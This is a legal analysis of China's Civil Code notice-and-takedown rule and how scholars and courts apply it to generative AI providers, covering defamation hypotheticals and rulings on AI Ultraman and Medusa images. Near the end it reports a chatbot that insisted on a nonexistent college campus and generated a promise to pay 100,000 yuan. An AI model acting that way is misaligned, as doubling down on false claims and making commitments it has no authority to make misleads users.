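# China's Civil Code notice-and-takedown rule and its application to generative AI providers

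## How the notice rule works for online platforms

Articles 1194 to 1197 of China's Civil Code determine who is liable when someone uses the internet to infringe another person's rights, whether by defamation, misuse of a photograph or piracy. A platform that only carries its users' posts is not liable for a user's wrong unless it received notice of the wrong, or knew or should have known of it, and then failed to act. The articles refer to the wrongdoer as a "network user". China's legislature adopted them in May 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT.

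Since 2023, Chinese scholars, drafters and courts have argued over who is liable when a platform's own system writes harmful content, a case that fits this scheme badly. The company behind the system might claim the platforms' protection, or it might face stricter liability as the producer of the content or of a defective product. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told courts to apply the platform rule, by reference, to AI output that infringes personality rights (rights in name, likeness, reputation, privacy and similar interests), so the details of that rule now also matter to AI companies.

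### Origin

In the United States, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives companies that host users' material a "safe harbour", meaning protection from damages for copyright infringement, if they remove the material promptly after a proper notice. China adopted a similar scheme, for copyright only, in the State Council's *Regulations on Protection of the Right of Communication through Information Network*, which took effect on 1 July 2006. In *DMCA对中国网络服务提供者责任的影响*, a conference presentation on the DMCA's influence in China, Wang (2016) compared the two texts and found that both protect a host from damages only if it did not know of the infringement and faced no obvious signs of it.

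Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law of 2009 extended notice and takedown to civil rights in general. Yao, in *公法阴影下的避风港*, counts the article among the many foreign transplants of section 512. The Civil Code replaced that law on 1 January 2021 and made the procedure more detailed. According to Cheng's *论我国《民法典》网络侵权责任中的通知规则* (2020), the Code specified what the notice and the user's reply must contain, set conditions for starting and ending a takedown, and added liability for a mistaken notice.

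The rule also changed form. The DMCA and the 2006 regulations exempt a host that meets their conditions, whereas Article 1195 of the Code makes a provider liable if it does not act on a notice. This difference led to a dispute about the article's purpose, which is described later.

### From notice to restoration

Articles 1195 and 1196 form the notice rule, also known in China as the notice-and-deletion rule. Under the *Civil Code of China* (National People's Congress, 2020), an injured person may first notify the provider and ask it to delete or block the material or disconnect a link to it. The notice must include the sender's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. For a copyright complaint, this evidence in practice means ownership documents and screenshots or links, according to Di Giacomo's *Copyright Takedown Laws in China Explained*. For personality rights, the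 Supreme People's Court (2014), in rules written for the old Article 36, required a name and contact details, a reason for the request, and a web address or other information precise enough to locate the content. If a notice did not meet these requirements, the provider was not responsible.

A provider that receives a valid notice must forward it to the user and take "necessary measures" in time, choosing them based on the preliminary evidence and the type of service. The Code gives deletion, blocking and disconnection as examples, but Wang's (2025) commentary on the article, *《民法典》第1195条(“通知—删除”规则)评注*, treats the list as open. The Code sets no deadline in hours or days. Under the 2014 rules, a court decides whether the provider acted in time by considering the nature of the service, the form and accuracy of the notice, and the type and extent of the infringement. Di Giacomo reports that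 large platforms often act within hours. They have little reason to wait, since under the 2014 rules a platform could answer a complaint from the user by pointing to the notice it had received.

Under Article 1196, the user can respond with a declaration of non-infringement, which must also contain preliminary evidence and the user's real identity. Xinmin Weekly (2020) gives the example of a person whose material is removed because they share a name with someone else. The provider forwards the declaration to the complainant and informs them that they may complain to the authorities or sue. If the provider is not notified of a complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable period after the declaration reaches the complainant, it must promptly end the measures. This leaves the platform with fewer disputes to judge itself. Long Jun, a law professor at Tsinghua University quoted in CGTN's *China's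 Civil Code* (2020), had objected that under the earlier law some platforms were acting as courts in cases that would be difficult even for a judge.

The length of a "reasonable period" depends on the type of dispute. For intellectual property, the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院によるネットワーク関連知的財産権侵害紛争におけるいくつかの法律適用の問題についての回答* (2020), a reply to questions from lower courts, excludes delays beyond the complainant's control, such as notarisation, but caps the whole period at 20 working days. The E-Commerce Law gives complainants 15 days if the dispute concerns a marketplace listing, while the DMCA has a window of 10 to 14 business days. The 15-day period may change. According to *China's proposed amendments to its 2019 E-Commerce Law*, a notice from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), the public could comment on draft amendments until 4 August 2026, and the timing of a final text was uncertain.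 Neither Chinese limit covers a defamation complaint about an ordinary post, for which the only requirement is that the period be "reasonable".

Under Article 1195, a sender whose mistaken notice harms the user or the provider is liable for the damage. This part of the article does not mention fault, and commentators disagree about whether an honest mistake is enough for liability. Cheng argues for liability without fault, while Wang would require intent or negligence. In intellectual property disputes, the 2020 reply is closer to Wang's position, because a sender who proves good faith is not liable even if the notice was factually wrong. The reply also lets courts award punitive damages when a bad-faith declaration leads a marketplace to lift its measures and the rights holder suffers loss.

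### The provider's own wrong, and the provider's knowledge

Under Article 1194, users and providers who themselves infringe another person's rights through the network are liable in tort, even without notice. Chinese writers therefore distinguish a technical service provider, which stores, transmits, links to or searches for material that others supply, from a content provider, which publishes its own. A news site that writes a defamatory article is a content provider for that article, even if it also hosts readers' comments.

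Even for its own content, a platform normally owes damages only if it was at fault, because fault liability is the default in Chinese tort law. Under Article 1165, a person who infringes another's rights through fault is liable, and the injured person normally has to show intent or negligence. Li (2025), in *《民法典》第1194条(网络侵权的一般规定)评注*, reads Articles 1194 and 1165 together, so that a claim for damages requires a user or provider, an infringing act through the network, an infringed right, fault, damage and causation. An order to stop a continuing infringement falls under Article 1167 and requires neither fault nor damage.

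Product liability is stricter because, under Articles 1202 and 1203, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even without proof of fault. The injured person may claim from the manufacturer or the seller, but must still prove the defect and that it caused the damage. Article 1206 adds duties after sale, including warnings and recalls. Punitive damages under Article 1207 are available only for death or serious physical harm, so they don't apply in a case that involves only reputation.

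Under Article 1197, the knowledge rule, a provider that knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did not take necessary measures is jointly and severally liable with the user, even if no one sent a notice. To decide whether a platform knew, courts applying the 2014 rules consider whether it recommended, ranked or edited the material, how obvious the infringement was, how widely the material circulated, and what preventive steps were technically possible. *Rules for determining civil liability of online platforms for IP infringement* (Wu and Li, 2026) adds repeat infringement by the same user and active promotion by algorithm. In an early copyright case from Wang's 2016 presentation, the Shanghai High People's Court held in 2008 that a site specialising in film and other entertainment must have known, or at least should have known, that a user's download address for a feature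 film was unauthorised, because posters and synopses made it clear what the film was.

A valid notice is the easiest way to prove knowledge, so Wang treats Article 1195 as both a special case of Article 1197 and a basis for a claim in its own right. The Guangzhou Internet Court disagreed in a case that Wu and Li describe. The company Solta complained twice to Baidu that a video falsely labelled its official account as counterfeit. Baidu found no infringement and left the video up. The court dismissed Solta's claims, holding that the notice rule exempts providers from liability and does not establish it. A platform can be liable for assisting a user only if the user committed a tort, and the video had not infringed Solta's reputation.

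There is little to dispute about the result, since Article 1195 itself begins with a user who "commits a tortious act". How the rule is classified matters more for a company that falls outside it. If the rule is an exemption, that company cannot use it as a defence, but the claimant must still prove liability on some other ground.

### What the platform owes: an example

Suppose a user falsely posts that an accountant stole from clients. The accountant loses 30,000 yuan of business before sending the platform a valid notice and another 70,000 yuan after the platform ignores it.

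| Situation | Owed by the user | Owed by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had no earlier knowledge and ignored the notice (Article 1195) | 100,000 yuan | 70,000 yuan, jointly with the user |
| The platform knew, or should have known, from the first day (Article 1197) | 100,000 yuan | Up to 100,000 yuan, jointly with the user |
| The platform wrote the post itself and was at fault (Articles 1194 and 1165) | No user involved | 100,000 yuan |

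The 70,000 in the first row is what the Code calls the "aggravated part" of the damage. Zhang (2026), in *多数人侵权责任的规范困境与出路*, explains that joint and several liability lets a creditor demand the whole sum from any of the debtors. The accountant can therefore collect all 70,000 from the platform if the user has vanished, but no more than 100,000 from the two together. The accountant can recover the first 30,000 only from the user.

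Article 1197 does not limit liability to the aggravated part of the loss, so the accountant has a reason to look for evidence that the platform knew about the post before the notice. If the platform's staff put the post on its front page on the first day, the accountant may also be able to recover the remaining 30,000 from the platform. If they did so only after the first 10,000 of loss, a court that ties liability to the effects of the platform's inaction would presumably hold it liable for only 90,000, though the article's wording does not settle the point. If the accusation was true, the accountant has no defamation claim, and the platform owes nothing for ignoring the notice.

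### What the rule assumes, and where generated output strains it

Articles 1195 and 1197 make a provider liable only where a user has infringed. Cheng (2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on AI and defamation, gives an example with no apparent infringing user. Someone asks a chatbot whether a certain actor was punished for tax evasion, and the system generates a false account of the punishment. The person asking has not defamed anyone, at least until they pass the answer on. On the Guangzhou court's reasoning, the provider has therefore not assisted a user's tort, and the actor would have to bring a claim under Article 1194. Forwarding the actor's notice to the person who asked would also achieve little, because that person has no post to defend. The rule fits much better when a user deliberately requests a degrading picture of a colleague, because that user is a wrongdoer in the ordinary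 sense and the provider's position is closer to that of a platform.

The procedure also requires a fixed item to remove. A post has an address, and deleting the post stops the harm from that copy. A chatbot's answer may exist only in one conversation, and deleting the conversation leaves the model able to produce the same falsehood for the next person, though that person may not get it. Cheng, discussing whether an answer to one user counts as publication, points out that users word their requests differently, outputs vary with them, and developers keep adjusting their systems. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong proposes that in copyright cases where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, necessary measures could include changing the relevant model parameters, the numerical values that determine the model's output. Changing parameters is much less exact than deleting a post,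 and it would make the 70,000 yuan in the example harder to calculate, because a court would have to estimate which later outputs a timely correction would have prevented.

The notice rule is meant for passive intermediaries. In Cheng's account, a technical service provider automatically carries or stores what users supply and takes no part in creating or editing it. Platforms stopped fitting this description well before generative AI, because they select and push content by algorithm. According to Yao, they also face a "paradoxical" arrangement in which Chinese private law frees them from any duty to screen posts but public law imposes one, so courts sometimes infer negligence from a breach of the public duty. Still, a platform that recommends a defamatory post did not write it, whereas an AI provider, meaning whoever offers the generative service to the public, supplies a system that composes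 the text. Cheng therefore treats the output as the provider's own act and concludes that the notice rule does not apply. Xiong accepts that generative services differ from storage and search in where their content comes from, how it is produced and how people use it, but would still apply the platform rules to them by analogy in copyright cases.

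## Whether a provider that generates the content can rely on the notice rule

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a named schoolteacher, and the chatbot falsely answers that a court convicted the teacher of bribery. The user tells the teacher, who sends the provider a screenshot and asks it to stop. Three weeks later, another user words the question differently and gets the same accusation. Chinese scholars disagree about what the provider owes the teacher before it receives the screenshot, after it receives it, and after the chatbot repeats the accusation.

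The disagreement is mainly about damages, since an order to stop an infringement does not depend on fault. For chatbot output, Cheng bases such an order on Article 995 of the Civil Code, which covers personality rights. It also matters that a stranger saw the answer, because reputation is what other people think of someone. In Cheng's view, an answer shown only to the teacher would normally not count as published.

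### The notice rule as a source of liability

Xu (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that the notice rule applies directly to AI providers because it imposes liability and does not grant immunity. The previous section describes the dispute over this classification. If Article 1195 were an immunity, a company would have to show that it was a passive intermediary of the kind protected, which is difficult when its own model generated the accusation. If the article makes companies liable for ignoring notices, their passivity matters less. In a 2023 article that Cheng summarises, Xu also argued against treating AI providers as content providers. Xu reasoned that they have less control over their output than a publisher does, and that Chinese law has few rules on content providers' liability, so the label would disrupt the existing system unnecessarily.

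Several parts of the procedure have to change. Xu would accept dialogue records and screenshots in place of a web address. The sender need not be the victim, so the stranger could have complained on the teacher's behalf. Xu does not think the lack of a counter-notice is reason enough to reject the rule, but it does remove a safeguard. A teacher who really had taken bribes could send the same screenshot. No one but the provider would have an interest in contradicting it, and the provider would have to check the facts itself.

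The necessary measures change most, because the provider must try to prevent the same content from being generated again. The provider warns the people using the AI and restricts service for users who induce harmful output. The duty lasts only for a limited time, and its extent depends on the business model and the state of the technology. The provider must tell the complainant if it finds that the model no longer produces the accusation.

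Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that before the provider receives a notice, it is usually not at fault and owes no damages, not even the cost of preparing the first notice. The main exception is a provider that broke its duties on training data or data labelling under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied to public-facing services since 15 August 2023. A provider that ignores a valid notice owes damages for the harm that follows, including the cost of further notices, and its fault may amount to intent.

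Fault is harder to judge when the content returns after the provider has taken measures. Xu says that the duty to take measures does not require a provider to guarantee that the content will never return. If the provider has blocked only some of the prompts that produce it, its degree of fault depends on the kind of measure and how well it worked. A provider would have a weak defence if it blocked only the stranger's exact wording and a paraphrase produced the accusation three weeks later. Its defence would be much better if it had tested many phrasings and still missed that one.

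Xu argues for low damages even when the provider is liable, because the provider did not intend to harm the teacher, its fault at the generation stage is negligence at most, and each answer reaches only one user. If the stranger posts the accusation online, Xu would hold the stranger liable for the resulting harm under Article 1175, which covers damage caused by third parties. Compensation for emotional distress would usually be available only if the provider did nothing after being notified. A court could award damages in advance for future repetitions only if they were likely and hard to prevent.

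Xu's other proposals are more generous to victims. False output would count as initial evidence of damage to reputation, and the provider would have to rebut it. Xu also supports statutory damages because ordinary people can rarely prove a financial loss. The provider should send a correction to the users who received the accusation or, if it cannot identify them, publish one on a dedicated page.

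The argument that the output has limited reach is not entirely convincing. It holds for a single conversation, but the answer the second user received shows that anyone who asked the right question could have received the same accusation. Xu accepts this point when discussing privacy, treating generated private information as disclosed to the public because anyone can start a conversation. Xu also acknowledges that low damages awards give providers little reason to fix their models, and relies on administrative penalties to make up for this.

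Classifying the rule as a source of liability also does not satisfy Article 1195's requirement that a user commit the infringement. A court would still have to read that requirement loosely or apply the rule by analogy. Xu's reading also helps providers less than it first appears to. If the rule only imposes liability, responding promptly to the screenshot does not excuse earlier negligence. Before notice, the provider is protected because it is not at fault, and it would have that protection without Article 1195.

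### The output as the provider's own act

Cheng argues that an AI system's output must be attributed to a person or company, because the system has no property and no legal personality. Cheng attributes the output to the provider because it controls the data, algorithm and model. People label the training data, and the quality of their labels affects the output's accuracy. Developers choose the algorithm and the training goals, which set the probabilities the model uses to compose its answers. In Cheng's account, the company built and maintained the system that wrote the sentence about the teacher, even though no one at the company wrote it. Zhou Xuefeng, whom Cheng cites, had concluded in 2023 that a language model's output is information its provider creates and publishes.

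On this view, neither the notice rule nor the knowledge rule can excuse the provider, but Cheng applies Article 1169 when the user is a wrongdoer. If a user deliberately generates insults about the teacher and the provider knows or should know but does nothing, the provider is jointly liable for assisting the user.

Even if the accusation is treated as the provider's own act, the teacher must still prove intent or negligence before the provider has to pay. Cheng tests negligence in two steps. A court first looks at the provider's statutory duties, such as those on training data and content review, and treats a breach as negligence. These are duties of means, so a provider that did what the rules require has not breached them merely because the model produced a falsehood. If the provider complied, or no specific duty existed, the court then asks whether the provider could have prevented the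 output with the technology available at the time.

For this test, Cheng draws on a 2025 article by Wang Liming, a prominent civil law scholar. According to Xu, Wang had already argued for fault liability in 2023. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports that, in the same year, he described falling behind technologically as the most significant danger for China. A standard tied to existing technology suits that concern because it does not penalise companies for errors that no one yet knows how to prevent.

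The provider may therefore owe the teacher damages from the first answer, before any screenshot. Its liability depends largely on whether the user had switched on web search. Without search, the model answers from its parameters alone, and Cheng would have the court consider how hard such errors are to eliminate. With search on, the provider is closer to someone republishing information and must take reasonable steps to verify it. If the chatbot linked to a real news page that wrongly reported the conviction, Cheng thinks the provider has done enough, because it cannot check every page. If the chatbot cited a court judgment at an address that does not exist, the provider was negligent.

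Once the screenshot arrives, the provider's relevant duty comes from Article 14 of the Interim Measures. A provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. Cheng treats a provider that knows its model will repeat a defamatory falsehood and does nothing as acting intentionally. The April 2023 draft of the Measures also required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content. Zou and Zhang use this duty to illustrate how regulators reduced providers' obligations after public consultation. Even under that draft, the deadline would not have passed when the teacher's accusation returned after three weeks.

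When the accusation does return, Cheng again asks what the provider could have done. A second false answer does not prove negligence, but a provider that had received the screenshot can hardly argue that the error was unforeseeable. The wording of the second prompt also matters. In an example Cheng borrows from American scholars, a user who asks what crimes a man committed expects facts, while one who asks for a story in which he commits a robbery knows that the answer is fiction, so the story does not defame him. If the second user had asked for a short story about a corrupt teacher, the provider would not be liable for it.

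Xu and Cheng therefore differ more in theory than in outcome. Both would hold the provider liable for ignoring the screenshot, and neither requires it to guarantee that the accusation never returns. In practice they differ over the period before notice, when Xu normally expects no fault and Cheng examines how the provider built and ran the system. A German case that Cheng discusses combines elements of both positions. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice treated Google's autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content and held it responsible in principle for unlawful ones, but generally only if it breached its duty to check them after a complaint.

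### Hosting and search rules by analogy

Xiong would keep AI providers within the platform rules, but only for copyright. The provider does not store the infringing work on its server in advance or decide which elements the output will contain. It delivers the result to one user, who chooses whether to publish it. Xiong therefore borrows from the rules on storage services, because AI systems depend on stored material, and from the rules on search services, because AI and search providers both return what a user asks for without knowing the result beforehand.

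Xiong would rather extend an existing category by analogy than create a new one, partly because other jurisdictions have made the same choice. American courts applied the rules for hosts to file-sharing services, online marketplaces and video sites. The EU's 2019 copyright directive placed heavier duties on large content-sharing platforms but still built on the hosting category. A new category would need its own full set of conditions for liability and exemption while the technology is still changing, and Xiong expects heavier duties to fall hardest on start-ups.

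Unlike a page found through a search engine, the bribery accusation may have no separate author whom the victim can sue, which weakens the comparison with search. Yao, whom Cheng also cites, points out that an AI search service gives the user an answer that the model has edited and processed, and concludes that its provider is not a technical service provider.

Xiong would treat a provider as one that should have known of an infringement if it steered users towards prompts that cause it. Otherwise, the provider would have no general duty to adjust its model in advance. Video platforms' matching software would not help much, because it compares uploads with original works and AI output is rarely a copy. Once a rights holder has complained, Xiong would require the provider to label the content as possibly subject to an infringement dispute and give users a way to object. Changes to the model's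 parameters would still depend on Xiong's test of reliable reproduction.

Xiong does not extend this scheme to reputation, and the teacher's case suggests why doing so would be difficult. The provider would normally owe nothing before the screenshot and a label afterwards, but a label would do little for a teacher accused of a crime. The screenshot shows one answer to one prompt, so it does not prove that the model reliably reproduces the accusation. The second answer suggests that the accusation is embedded in the model, but it came from a different prompt, and Xiong tests for a stable link between a specific prompt and the content. In defamation cases, a court would do better to ask whether the model keeps making the same claim about the same person, however users phrase the question.

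Some other copyright proposals would require providers to do more in advance. *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建* (Huang and Yang, 2024) proposes a new safe harbour for AI providers in return for duties that include removing duplicate works from the training data, reducing the model's tendency to memorise them and filtering output at a rights holder's request.

*生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构* (Wang Chongmin and Gu, 2026) varies the provider's duties according to how far the output departs from the user's input. The duties are heaviest for near-copies of the input and include warnings and prompt blocking. For output that expresses the input differently, the provider follows a graduated notice procedure, with stronger measures for repeat infringement. For output that responds creatively to the input, the provider is liable only if it knew of the specific infringement. An accusation produced in response to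 a neutral question seems to belong in the last group, so the provider's duty would be lightest where the model contributed most. Cheng's reasoning supports the opposite result, because it treats the model's contribution as what makes the output the provider's own.

Yang Xianbin's *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024) describes the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager. In Yang's view, a provider that neglects its duty to review content in principle bears only supplementary liability, paying where the main wrongdoer does not and then claiming the money back. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it is jointly liable. Supplementary liability works when a user sets out to defame someone, because the user is the main wrongdoer. In the teacher's case there is no main wrongdoer, so it is unclear what the provider's liability would supplement.

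### The case for stricter liability

Article 9 of the Interim Measures requires providers to bear the responsibility of a "network information content producer" in accordance with law. This is the most direct textual support for treating an AI provider as the author of what its system writes. Xiong replies that the phrase belongs to public law. It comes from a 2020 regulation on online content, which defines such a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes information online. Both that regulation and the Interim Measures rest on administrative statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Xiong argues that these rules serve national security and the public interest and cannot by themselves establish liability for copyright infringement. The same objection would apply to a defamation claim, although Cheng shows that a court can still use the Measures as evidence of the care a provider should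 have taken.

Even if Article 9 did apply in private law, it would not make liability strict, because content providers too normally owe damages only if they were at fault. The label would only remove the provider's argument that someone else committed the infringement. Stricter liability needs a separate legal basis:

| Basis of liability | What has to be proved about the provider |
|---|---|
| Fault, including for a content producer | The teacher proves intent or negligence |
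| Presumed fault | The provider proves that it was not at fault |
| Product liability | The teacher proves a defect, and the provider's care is no defence in itself |

One argument for product liability is that the teacher has no contract with the provider, cannot inspect the model and does not know how the provider trained it. Another is that the provider earns money from a system it knows will sometimes produce falsehoods, and can spread the cost across its customers. The duties to warn and recall after sale under Article 1206 also suit a harm that may recur weeks later.

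One objection to product liability is that a chatbot may not be a product. Xu would generally apply product liability when generative AI is built into a physical device such as a humanoid robot, and Cheng classes an online chatbot as a network service. A defect would also be hard to define. A manufacturer can test a brake before selling the car, but a chatbot's answers vary with the question and the model version, and no one can inspect them all in advance. If every false statement were a defect, the provider would in effect insure everyone its system might mention against such statements. If a defect meant that a safer design was available, the court would be asking much the same question as in Cheng's test for negligence, and the teacher would need similar expert evidence.

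The third objection is cost. Xiong and Wang Liming both give weight to the industry's development, but Xiong offers no figures for what stricter liability would cost. Xu's work on damages weakens the objection somewhat, because if awards were as low as Xu recommends, strict liability would cost little in each case. The total could still be large for a service that makes small errors about many people. Wu objects on principle in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, arguing that calling an AI activity "high-risk" does not justify strict liability and that a fault standard lets a court assess the conduct of everyone involved.

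Not all scholars who reject strict liability defend the notice rule. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* keeps fault as the basis of liability but argues that notice and deletion fails systematically when content is generated in a distributed way, and it proposes adding duties of active prevention. No-fault liability also has academic support. Xu cites a 2024 article of Xu's own as an example, but that position is hard to reconcile with the statement in Xu's 2025 article that a provider usually has no fault, and therefore no liability, before notice.

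Presumed fault is a more modest change, and some of the draft AI laws discussed later adopt it. Zhu (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, would apply it when an AI provider generates false personal information while acting as a personal information processor. In other cases, Zhu would require ordinary fault. A false claim that a real, named person has a criminal conviction seems to fall within that proposal if the provider counts as a processor. Yang Lixin and Huang (2025), in *非法利用与重复生成*, also propose presumed fault, but for an AI drawing tool that repeatedly generates images infringing someone's copyright in an AI-generated picture.

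A presumption of fault would address the teacher's main practical difficulty with Cheng's approach. The provider has the training records, the test results and the log of what it did after the screenshot arrived, while the teacher has two screenshots. The provider would have to produce those records or pay damages, though it could still avoid liability by showing that it had taken the precautions available at the time. The courts have so far required proof of fault. Liang describes their approach as a fault-based framework adapted to AI, citing the Hangzhou Internet Court's January 2026 judgment on a chatbot's false answer about a university campus.

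## What Chinese courts decided between 2024 and 2026

Chinese courts gave five widely discussed rulings on AI providers between February 2024 and the spring of 2026. Three concerned pictures of fictional characters and two false answers. The provider lost three of the five. The courts seldom based their decisions on the notice rule, because they mostly asked who had made the content and how much care the provider had taken.

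### Ultraman in Guangzhou

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in a case about AI-generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, just over a month after the claimant filed. The claimant held exclusive rights in the character, and the defendant ran a website with a chat function and an image generator. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the image generator used another company's model through a programming interface. The claimant entered prompts such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna" and received pictures that resembled the character. The claimant asked for 300,000 yuan, an order to stop the alleged infringement, and the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data.

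The defendant argued that a third party supplied the image service. The court rejected this argument and held the site directly liable. It found that pictures reproducing the character almost entirely infringed the reproduction right, and that pictures keeping parts of it and adding new features infringed the adaptation right. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the right to communicate works online instead of the adaptation right, but Bird & Bird report that the court chose not to decide whether the site had infringed that right.

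Ran and colleagues read the judgment as close to strict liability because generating the pictures was enough for infringement, whatever the site knew or could control. The departure from fault-based liability is smaller than that suggests, because only damages require fault, and the court considered fault when it set them. It assessed the site against the Interim Measures, which require providers to offer a complaint channel, warn users against infringing others' rights and label AI output. It found the site at fault but awarded only 10,000 yuan, including costs, partly because the infringement had limited reach and the site had tried to prevent further infringement.

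The court also ordered the site to adopt measures such as keyword filters to stop users from generating substantially similar pictures. It refused the request about training data because the defendant had not trained the model. Neither Bird & Bird nor Ran and colleagues report any ruling on the notice rule. Complaints appear in the judgment only in connection with the duty to provide a channel for them.

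### Ultraman in Hangzhou

The second Ultraman case concerned LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to adapt an existing image model with little computing power by training a small add-on file on a set of pictures. The adapted model then draws the character or style in those pictures. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 and that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. The appeal's case number is (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332.

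According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, users uploaded Ultraman pictures, chose a base model, adjusted its settings and trained a LoRA model. The LoRA model's cover and sample pictures closely resembled Ultraman. Users could then publish the model, and anyone who applied it could generate new Ultraman pictures and download or share them.

The claimant sued the platform for 300,000 yuan, alleging unfair competition and infringement of its right to communicate the work online. According to Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025), the platform replied that it had only integrated third-party open-source models and given users tools to train them. It therefore claimed the safe harbour for material that users supply.

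The court agreed that the platform had not infringed directly. Users had given the commands that determined the content, the platform had neither uploaded the reference pictures nor published the results, and there was no evidence that it had conspired with users. The court also accepted that a provider cannot fully monitor what users enter or what its models generate, and has no general duty to screen everything in advance. It could be liable only for contributing to the users' infringement, and only if it was at fault. Ran and colleagues list the factors the court used to decide this:

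- the nature of the service;
- how famous the work was and how obvious the infringement was;
- how widely generative AI could spread the infringement;
- the platform's business model and how it profited;
- whether it had taken reasonable preventive measures on its own initiative.

Several factors counted against the platform. It was a commercial service, Ultraman is famous, the infringement was obvious, and the platform had not taken adequate preventive measures, though it could have. A shared LoRA model also multiplies the harm, because every user who applies it can make further copies. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the platform facilitated the "consistent generation" of Ultraman images for commercial gain.

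The court rejected the platform's safe-harbour defence because the platform should have known of the infringement. This reasoning follows the knowledge rule, which applies even without a notice, so the court did not need to hold that a generative service can never use the notice rule. The result also shows that the notice rule gives little protection to a platform that displays a famous character on its own pages.

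The court awarded 30,000 yuan, including costs, and ordered the platform to delete the published pictures and LoRA models, stop offering those models and take effective preventive measures. It refused to order the platform to delete everything related to Ultraman, because users might study or enjoy stored pictures without publishing them, and licensees might use them lawfully. It also dismissed the unfair competition claim.

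### Medusa in Shanghai

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai decided a case involving a similar service, with the opposite result for the platform. A user had trained a LoRA model on pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it on an image-generation platform. Other users could then generate pictures of her from their own prompts. The rights holder sued both the user and the platform. According to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it alleged infringement of its reproduction, adaptation and online communication rights.

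The court held the user directly liable for reproducing the character and communicating it online, and ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan. It cleared the platform of direct and indirect infringement. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Intellectual Property 2026*, it did so because the platform had set up a complaint mechanism and put intellectual property clauses in its user agreement, and nothing showed that the platform was at fault. *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), an automated summary in the OECD's incident database, adds that the platform had complied with its takedown obligations.

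The notice procedure served as evidence of care in this ruling, and it appears to have helped the provider more than in any of the other four. The court had not published the judgment when Li and colleagues wrote, so it is unclear whether the takedown decided the case or only supported a finding that the platform had been careful anyway. A complaint form and a clause in a user agreement are modest precautions, and the Hangzhou court had expected more where the character was famous and the infringement obvious.

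The Medusa case appears to have been appealed. In May 2026, MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported that a Shanghai court had upheld a ruling against a user who trained and published image models based on a popular Chinese animation character, and had again cleared the platform. Those facts match Medusa.

### The false campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court's next ruling was China's first on a "hallucination", a false statement that an AI model generates as if it were fact. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about admissions at a vocational college in Yunnan, and the chatbot gave inaccurate information about a campus. The newspaper report *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) recounts the rest of the conversation. When the man objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if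 the information was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the college's website, it generated a reply acknowledging the error and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

On 25 July 2025 he sued the company that had developed the model and ran the application, claiming 9,999 yuan. He argued that the answer had misled him and that the promise bound the company. The company replied that the model's output was not a declaration of the company's intent, that it had taken reasonable care, and that he had suffered no actual loss.

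The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the court's reasoning. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a binding promise. The system was not the company's agent or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. The man also could not reasonably rely on the promise because such output is so unpredictable.

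The court gave three reasons for treating the chatbot as a service rather than a product: the Interim Measures regulate generative AI as a service; a chatbot lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable quality measures that product law presupposes; and strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation, contrary to current policy. The court therefore applied ordinary fault liability under Article 1165. The argument about quality measures is the strongest, though it applies more to open-ended chatbots than to a model that performs one narrow, testable task. The classification in the Interim Measures is a weaker reason because the Measures are public law.

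To test for fault, the court used a duty of care that can change with the technology and the setting. It separated three duties:

- Providers must review toxic, harmful and unlawful content strictly, but they do not have to guarantee that every other answer is accurate. With so many unpredictable questions, checking every output would exceed current technical capacity.
- Providers must tell users clearly that AI generates the answers and that they may be wrong. Questions that involve personal safety or property call for more prominent warnings.
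- Providers must use the accuracy measures common in the industry. The standard is higher for services such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

The company had placed notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface. It had completed the required security filing and assessment, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court considered these measures enough for an ordinary question-answering service and found no fault and no harm to the man's rights. Neither side appealed. Liang dates the judgment to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect.

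The notice rule had little relevance to this case because no user had infringed anyone's rights, and the claimant was the user himself. He had corrected the chatbot repeatedly, but CTILS does not report that the court treated his messages as a notice to the company. Even if the court had done so, Article 1195 would have been a poor fit, because the harm he alleged came from his own conversation.

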